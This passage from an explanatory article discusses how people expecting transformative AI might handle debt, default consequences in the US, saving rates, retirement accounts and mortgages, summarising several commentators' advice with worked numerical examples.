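Consider a borrower who earns $4,000 a month after tax and pays $500 of it on a fixed-rate loan:

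| What happens | New monthly pay | Share of pay that goes to the loan | What the rest buys, at the original prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $4,000 | 12.5% | $3,500 |
| Prices and pay double | $8,000 | 6.25% | $3,750 |
| Prices double, pay stays the same | $4,000 | 12.5% | $1,750 |
| Prices halve, pay stays the same | $4,000 | 12.5% | $7,000 |
| Prices and pay halve | $2,000 | 25% | $3,000 |
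| Prices halve, pay falls by three quarters | $1,000 | 50% | $1,000 |

If prices halve and pay stays the same, the borrower is much better off and can easily repay the loan. This is roughly what people who expect abundance have in mind. If prices halve but pay falls by three quarters, half of the borrower's income goes to the lender.

Interest can add to the effect of changing prices on a debt or offset it. At a fixed 6%, inflation of 10% a year makes the real rate about −3.6%, so the lender loses purchasing power. If prices fall by 5% a year instead, the real rate is about 11.6%. A borrower can reduce the interest by refinancing at a lower rate, but lenders usually want proof of income, which someone who has just lost a job can't give.

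The interest rate on a variable-rate loan can fall when market rates fall, but it can also rise. On a new thirty-year mortgage of $300,000, an increase from 6% to 10% would raise the monthly payment from about $1,800 to about $2,630. In the simple growth model described earlier, very fast growth pushes real rates far above 10%. Most American mortgages and all new federal student loans have fixed rates. Most credit cards have variable rates, so the debt that is easiest to run up is also the most exposed if fast AI growth raises interest rates.

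### What happens to a borrower who stops paying

Federal student borrowers in the United States can ask to pause or reduce payments for a time through deferment or forbearance, or to join a plan that ties payments to income. The U.S. Department of Education introduced a new income-based plan on July 1, 2026. If a borrower pays on time but the payment doesn't cover the interest, the plan waives the unpaid interest. In some cases the department also adds a small payment so that the principal falls each month. Someone who loses a job to AI can use these arrangements without breaking the contract, but they have to apply before they default.

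A borrower who stops paying a federal student loan is delinquent from the first missed payment, and a credit report may show the late payments once they are more than 90 days overdue. After 270 days the loan is in default, according to Federal Student Aid's *Student Loan Default and Collections*. The borrower then can't get deferment, forbearance or an income-based plan until they resolve the default. If they do nothing for another 65 days, the government reports the default to four credit agencies, which can make it harder to rent a home or get another loan.

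Once a borrower has gone more than 360 days without paying, the government can, without a court order, require their employer to withhold up to 15% of their disposable pay. It could take $525 a month from someone with $3,500 in monthly disposable pay, while the standard ten-year payment on a $30,000 loan at 6% would have been about $333. The Treasury can also withhold tax refunds and some federal benefits, including Social Security, after giving 65 days' notice. If a basic income were paid as a federal benefit, the Treasury might be able to withhold part of it too, unless Congress exempted it as it did the pandemic relief checks.

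The government has not been using all of these powers. In January 2026 the U.S. Department of Education delayed wage garnishment and the seizure of tax refunds, though it kept reporting defaults to credit agencies. An adviser to borrowers told the news service Stateline that she expects collections to start in 2027. Someone who stops paying in December 2026 would not be 360 days behind until about the end of 2027, so the pause may end before it could help them.

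Borrowers can get out of default, but it takes time or costs money. One way, which Federal Student Aid calls rehabilitation, requires nine agreed payments. The government then asks the credit agencies to remove the record of default, though the earlier late payments stay on the credit report. Replacing the defaulted loan with a new consolidation loan is quicker, but it adds collection costs and unpaid interest to the balance, and the default can stay on the report for up to ten years.

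Student debt is harder to cancel in bankruptcy than most other debts. Congress feared that easy cancellation would threaten the loan program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bankruptcy and Student Loans*. Borrowers must therefore bring a separate case and prove that repayment would cause "undue hardship". Under the test that most courts use, they have to show that they can't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that their hardship is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Department Attorneys Regarding Student Loan Bankruptcy Litigation* (2022) tells government lawyers to support cancellation when all three conditions hold. The Trump administration has kept this process, according to *The Effective but Underutilized Way to Discharge Student Loan Debt in Bankruptcy*.

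Someone who could have paid but stopped because they expected AGI would have trouble showing good faith. The Department of Justice considers whether borrowers made reasonable efforts to earn money, control their expenses and repay. Past non-payment doesn't disqualify them if there is other evidence of good faith, but a deliberate decision not to pay would count against them. A borrower whose occupation AI had eliminated would have a better case, especially after long unemployment, which the department treats as a sign that the inability to pay will last.

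Student loans are in worse shape than the other main kinds of household debt. Farrington (2026), in *Student Loan Delinquency Rises To 10.9% Even As Fewer Borrowers Fall Behind*, reports from Federal Reserve Bank of New York data that 10.9% of balances were at least 90 days late or in default at the end of September 2026, up from 9.4% a year earlier. The share of balances newly falling that far behind dropped from 14.26% to 7.72%. The overall share can rise while fewer people fall behind because old defaults stay in the figures until they are resolved.

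A homeowner who misses a mortgage payment usually owes a late fee after about two weeks. Federal rules generally forbid the company that collects the payments from starting foreclosure until the borrower is more than 120 days behind. During that time the borrower can ask for easier terms or sell the house. After that the lender can force a sale, which takes months in some states and years in others. The borrower keeps any money left after the loan and costs are paid, but in many states may owe the difference if the sale doesn't cover them. A shortfall is more likely if AI has put many people in the same town out of work at once.

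Few mortgages currently reach serious delinquency or foreclosure. Mortgage balances became seriously delinquent, meaning at least 90 days late, at an annual rate of 1.52% in the second quarter, up from 1.29% a year earlier, according to the New York Fed (2026). About 55,000 people had a new foreclosure on their credit reports that quarter, according to its *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026).

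Card balances became seriously delinquent at a rate of 6.97%. Card debt isn't secured by a house, so the card company adds late fees, may raise the interest rate, and usually writes the debt off after about 180 days. The write-off is only an accounting step, and the borrower still owes the money. The company, or a firm that buys the debt, can sue and, if it wins, collect from the borrower's bank account or wages. Federal law generally caps wage garnishment for such debts at a quarter of disposable pay, and some states set lower limits.

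Upsolve, a nonprofit that helps people file for bankruptcy, explains that Chapter 7 can clear card debt. The filer may have to give up some property, and the bankruptcy can stay on their credit report for ten years. The card company can also object that the borrower obtained the money by fraud. The law presumes fraud for luxury purchases above a modest total in the 90 days before filing, and the company can try to prove it for older purchases. If a borrower ran up card debt with no intention of repaying it and wrote about the plan on a forum, the post would be evidence of fraud.

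About 5% of all household debt was in some kind of trouble in the third quarter of 2026, close to the level before the pandemic (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*).

Other countries place more of the risk on the lender. Students from England who started university since August 2023 repay 9% of what they earn above £25,000 a year, so a graduate on £35,000 pays £900 a year. The government cancels any balance left after 40 years. If that graduate lost their job to AI, the payments would stop until they earned enough again, with no default, court case or damaged credit record. An American with a bank loan of the same size would have to keep paying or negotiate with the lender.

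## Advice on saving, borrowing and repaying under short timelines

Almost everyone who advises people with short timelines warns against heavy borrowing, but their advice on saving ranges from a fraction of the usual amount to more than usual. They disagree about saving mainly because they are preparing for different futures.

### How much to save

Mowshowitz thinks a person worried about AGI should still save for retirement "to most (but not all) of the extent" that they would in a normal world. He prefers to call this building up assets, because the money might be useful long before retirement and because having started with capital could be very important in some worlds after AGI.

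In *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, an Effective Altruism Forum user named David proposes that people estimate the chance, X%, that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the time they plan to retire, and save X% of what they would otherwise have saved.

Consider a 35-year-old who would normally save $1,000 a month, or 15% of their income, until 65. If they see a 40% chance of reaching 65 without transformative AI, they save $400 instead. If AI never comes, they never revise the figure, and their savings earn 5% a year above inflation, they retire with about $326,000 instead of $815,000. David expects young people to reevaluate as they learn more, which would help. If AI is equally likely to arrive in any year and hasn't arrived by the time they are 45, their chance of reaching 65 without it has risen to 54%, and they should be saving $540.

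If savings become worthless once AI arrives, the rule is roughly right for someone whose satisfaction depends on the logarithm of their spending, as in the earlier borrowing example. That person should save about 6.6% of their income, compared with the rule's 6%. But many people mind poverty more than a logarithm implies. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the cube of spending, the person should save 11.5%, more than three quarters of the normal amount. David's own first calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than his rule recommends.

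A bigger problem is that the rule doesn't account for the period just before AI makes savings unnecessary. Suppose the 35-year-old loses their job to AI after five years, and abundance arrives a year later. Leaving out investment growth, they would have $24,000 if they had followed the rule and $60,000 if they had saved normally. If they spend $4,000 a month, the $24,000 would run out after six months, while the $60,000 would last fifteen. A new job might also pay less than the old one, if wages fall as Barnett thinks they could.

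David makes an exception for people who expect AI to automate their jobs soon, though he suspects that being able to change direction quickly would help them more than savings. The exception may cover most of the people who would use the rule, since AI could probably do their jobs before it could transform the economy.

Cash may also be unusually valuable in those years. *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (2023) is a discussion of investing in which Will Eden, who has a finance background, says he expects a fast-growing economy to have more good projects than money to pay for them, so anyone with cash could earn very high returns. A commenter under *Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong post against saving for more than twenty years ahead, suggested that when AI first finds cures for aging and most diseases, clinics may have few places and give them partly according to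 wealth. Having money might save a person's life while that shortage lasts, whether for one year or twenty.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends preparing for AGI by building up significant savings before the pay for human work collapses (*How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, 2024). He again recommended saving more in 2025, on the Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*.

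Mainstream advisers also favor saving, for less dramatic reasons. In *Adapting to AI*, Pensky (2026) describes how BlackRock, an asset manager that sells retirement funds, modeled the effect of AI on household finances. In the model, households that foresaw a gradual change in their pay could adjust early, while those that didn't had to cut spending more sharply later or take more investment risk. The model covers changes in pay and longer lives, but not AI catastrophe or abundance. Pensky recommends saving slightly more, since AI makes incomes harder to predict even if the average doesn't change. In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, Varghese (2026) accepts that cheaper services can help but thinks that pay and a household's biggest bills matter more. A Fox News commentator called Musk's advice not to save "reckless" for everyday Americans.

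Much of this disagreement disappears after accounting for a person's existing savings. Someone with a month's expenses in the bank has the most to fear from losing their job, and Todd's advice suits them better than David's. Soares and Yudkowsky say on their book's website that they would be financially fine if they retired tomorrow. Someone in that position risks little by contributing less to a retirement account.

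### Spending sooner

In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, John-Clark Levin thinks people in their thirties or younger are usually better off spending a dollar now than after 2050. He is talking about money they already have, not credit card borrowing, and he also supports keeping an emergency fund.

David is less keen on rushing through a bucket list, because most of the items will become easier and cheaper if AI goes well. He would rather people gave the money to causes they care about while it can still make a difference. Levin himself writes that there will be plenty of time to hike the Andes later, but that people now in their eighties and nineties may die before medicine can extend their lives. On that reasoning, the best trips to take now are with elderly relatives.

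Commenters under *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* raised a different objection, that invested money could multiply enormously. One of them, Eli, imagined $1,000 growing to $1 million by 2040, which would take growth of about 64% a year, and to a trillion dollars by 2050, enough to buy fractions of galaxies. Eli didn't think this was likely and accepted that money might also become worthless, but thought the possibility made it unclear whether to take the trip to Italy.

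Levin replied that few people have access to investments with expected returns that high, after allowing for catastrophe and government redistribution of wealth. He also thought the galaxy scenario required a very particular concentration of power, in which the rich permanently shut billions of people out of the future but never dispossess someone who put $7,500 into Nvidia instead of going to Italy.

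This answer works for galaxies but is less convincing for the next few years, when $7,500 could cover almost two months of expenses for someone who has lost their job. Another commenter, a computer science student, told David they planned to buy AI stocks as protection against automation. David thought that was reasonable but suggested some diversification, which matters because AI stocks could fall when their owner needs to sell.

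### Getting at retirement savings early

People with short timelines often dislike retirement accounts because they can't freely use the money until they are old. Mowshowitz considers this a modest problem because, he says, an American can empty such an account in about a week by paying a penalty of 10% of the balance, plus income tax.

As of 2026, the 10% penalty still generally applies to withdrawals before age 59½. But access can be harder than Mowshowitz suggests. Someone who still works for the employer that runs their 401(k) usually has to show hardship to withdraw money, or else borrow from the account, typically up to half the balance and no more than $50,000. After leaving the job, they can move the money to an individual retirement account (IRA) and withdraw it when they like. People can also withdraw up to $10,000 from an IRA for a first home without the penalty.

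Mowshowitz adds that within a few years the tax advantages should outweigh the penalty. Whether they do depends on the saver's tax rate at withdrawal. If someone who pays 22% tax sets aside $1,000 of their pay, an ordinary account receives $780 after tax, while a traditional 401(k) receives the full $1,000. An early withdrawal from the 401(k) at the same tax rate would leave 68% of the balance after tax and the penalty. If both accounts hold stocks that grow 7% a year, and the owner pays 15% tax on the ordinary account's gains when selling, the 401(k) takes more than 28 years to catch up.

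If the owner has lost their job, however, their tax rate might be 12%. Tax and the 10% penalty then take 22%, the same share they would have paid in tax on the original wages, so the 401(k) does at least as well from the start. If the employer adds 50 cents for every dollar, the $1,000 becomes $1,500, and $1,020 remains even after 22% tax and the penalty. It therefore makes sense to contribute enough to get the full match, provided the employee stays long enough to keep it.

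A Roth IRA avoids most of the problem. Savers pay tax on the money before they put it in, and can take out their contributions at any time without further tax or penalty. Withdrawing investment gains before age 59½ normally means paying tax and a penalty, but after that the gains are usually tax-free. Even someone who expects the world to end by 2030 gives up little by using a Roth IRA, as long as they won't need the gains. In 2026, people under 50 could contribute up to $7,500 in total across their IRAs, though high earners can't contribute to a Roth IRA directly.

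### Why a mortgage is different

Mowshowitz's one exception to his advice against heavy debt is a mortgage, because it lets an ordinary person borrow a large sum for decades at a relatively low rate, with good tax treatment. If AGI is likely to push interest rates up, it helps to fix the rate beforehand. The participants in *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* wanted to avoid owning long-term bonds for the same reason, since bonds lose value when rates rise. A homeowner with a fixed-rate mortgage is in the opposite position to a bondholder and benefits from the rise. Todd also thinks long-term fixed-rate debt may pay off in an AGI boom, alongside large savings.

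Suppose someone borrows $300,000 for thirty years at 6%, and the rate on new mortgages then rises to 10%. An investor would now pay only about $205,000 for the borrower's remaining payments, so on paper the borrower is $95,000 better off. To benefit, they need to stay in the house and have spare cash to invest at the new rates. If they lose their job and have to sell, they must repay the full balance. If rates fall instead, an American borrower who still has an income can usually refinance without a penalty.

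The house also provides somewhere to live and something to sell. But Mowshowitz warns that buying a house ties up capital and ties the owner to one place, and suggests asking how hard the purchase would be to undo. If selling the house costs 6% of its price, someone who bought with a 10% deposit and has to move within a year loses more than half of the deposit.

Kreutter would also avoid owning a home in places like New York, where well-paid knowledge workers support house prices, because AI could take the owner's job and potential buyers' jobs at the same time. He suggested somewhere more like Wisconsin.

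This advice was easier to give to people who already had cheap mortgages. One participant in the 2023 dialogue had a "very favorable" fixed rate and said the loan was a good trade even without considering AI, which made it better. Mortgage rates are normally higher than the ten-year Treasury yield, which was about 5% in early December 2026, so a new buyer can't get the 3% loans that were common in 2021.

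The case for a mortgage doesn't extend to borrowing from a broker to buy stocks, because the interest rate on such a margin loan follows short-term rates and the broker can sell the investments if their value drops. In the dialogue's cautionary example about AGI, an investor with $10,000 who borrows another $10,000 would pay $5,000 a year in interest if rates reached 50%. If a sudden crash cut stock prices by 75%, the investor would have $5,000 of stock and a $10,000 debt.

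### Which debts to repay first

For debts a person already has, a useful question is how much it costs to keep cash in the bank instead of using it to repay them. With safe savings at 4%, and ignoring tax, keeping $10,000 available has these costs:

| Debt | Interest rate | Yearly cost of keeping $10,000 in savings |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 22% | $1,800 |
| Personal loan | 12% | $800 |
| Student loan | 6% | $200 |
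| Mortgage from 2021 | 3% | None (a gain of $100) |

Credit card debt should usually be repaid first, once the borrower has a small cash reserve and is getting any employer match. By the earlier calculation, a borrower would have to expect nearly a 15% chance of AGI each year for carrying the balance to make sense. Repaying the card also frees up credit for an emergency, although the card company can lower the limit. Other variable-rate debts should also get some priority, since rapid AI growth could raise their interest rates.

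Cheap fixed-rate debt is different, because paying it on schedule and keeping the savings makes sense even for someone with no view about AGI. Paying $200 a year to have $10,000 on hand is inexpensive insurance for someone who might lose their job. Extra payments on a typical mortgage or car loan shorten the loan but don't reduce next month's bill, so a borrower who puts all their savings into the loan and is then laid off still owes the same monthly payment and has no cash.

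Stopping payments altogether is a much worse way to keep cash, because of the costs and penalties that follow default.

### Keeping the freedom to change jobs

Some people with short timelines want to work on AI safety, often for less than they earn now. Suppose taking such a job would cut a software engineer's monthly take-home pay from $8,000 to $4,500, and their living costs are $3,800. They could still afford a $400 loan payment, but a $1,000 payment would rule out the job.

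Debt also makes it harder to survive a gap in funding, a common worry for independent researchers who live on short grants. A six-month gap would cost the same person $22,800 in living expenses, and the $1,000 monthly loan payment would add $6,000. Commenters under *Rational retirement plans* also argued for saving, because a large reserve would allow someone to leave their job and work on alignment for a few years, or pay someone else to. One added that people who learn to live on much less than they earn can change course more easily because they are less attached to an expensive way of life.

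Savings can also make it easier to speak out. Habryka considered a fund that would buy company shares from safety researchers at AI labs, so that they wouldn't ruin their finances by blowing the whistle or calling for a halt. A researcher with large debts and no savings would be under similar pressure to keep quiet.

This complicates David's suggestion that people donate much of what they don't save for retirement. A safety worker who gives away their reserve may have to leave the field when a grant ends. Mowshowitz agrees that spending money now is more attractive if it could improve the outcome, because money loses impact over time. But he also wants people to stay "sane and healthy and financially intact" in case they later get a chance to make a real difference.

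### Planning for a normal future

Mowshowitz thinks people should prepare for a normal future even if they consider doom very likely. He gives the example of the RAND Corporation, the research institute that worked on American nuclear strategy. Its employees famously didn't contribute to their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to use them. He allows that this may not have been so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster, but those who lived to retire still needed an income.

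Much of Mowshowitz's argument is about the present. People who know they aren't ready for a normal future will feel stressed now, and more so as their bills come closer. They may also find it hard to admit they were wrong about AI, since they would then have to face the consequences of what they did with their money. The damage can spread to people who love them and colleagues who have to rely on them. He had watched some people burn their bridges over an earlier set of alarming beliefs, which he thinks they had largely picked up from one another.

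He supports doing the most important bucket list items sooner, but expects that a life devoted to having a good time would soon feel empty. He bases this on his own observation rather than research, and acknowledges that people differ. A commenter on David's post cared only about being happy from day to day, and saw no reason to regret an unfinished bucket list after death. Someone like that might enjoy spending freely, though debt collectors could still make life unpleasant before AGI arrives.

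Others describe saving as a comfort in itself. One commenter under *Rational retirement plans* said their main reason to keep contributing was probably the sense of normalcy it gave them at little cost. Another pointed out that a person used to living on 80% of their salary can absorb a large bill or a burst of inflation without going into debt.

A reply to David questioned whether people owe their future selves anything. The commenter argued that if a person is only a chain of connected memories and intentions, saving for a distant retirement is a bit like saving for someone else's, and saw little reason to save for anything more than five or ten years away. Even if this view justifies saving less, it is a poor argument for borrowing, because it implies that the loan would be repaid by someone else who never agreed to it.
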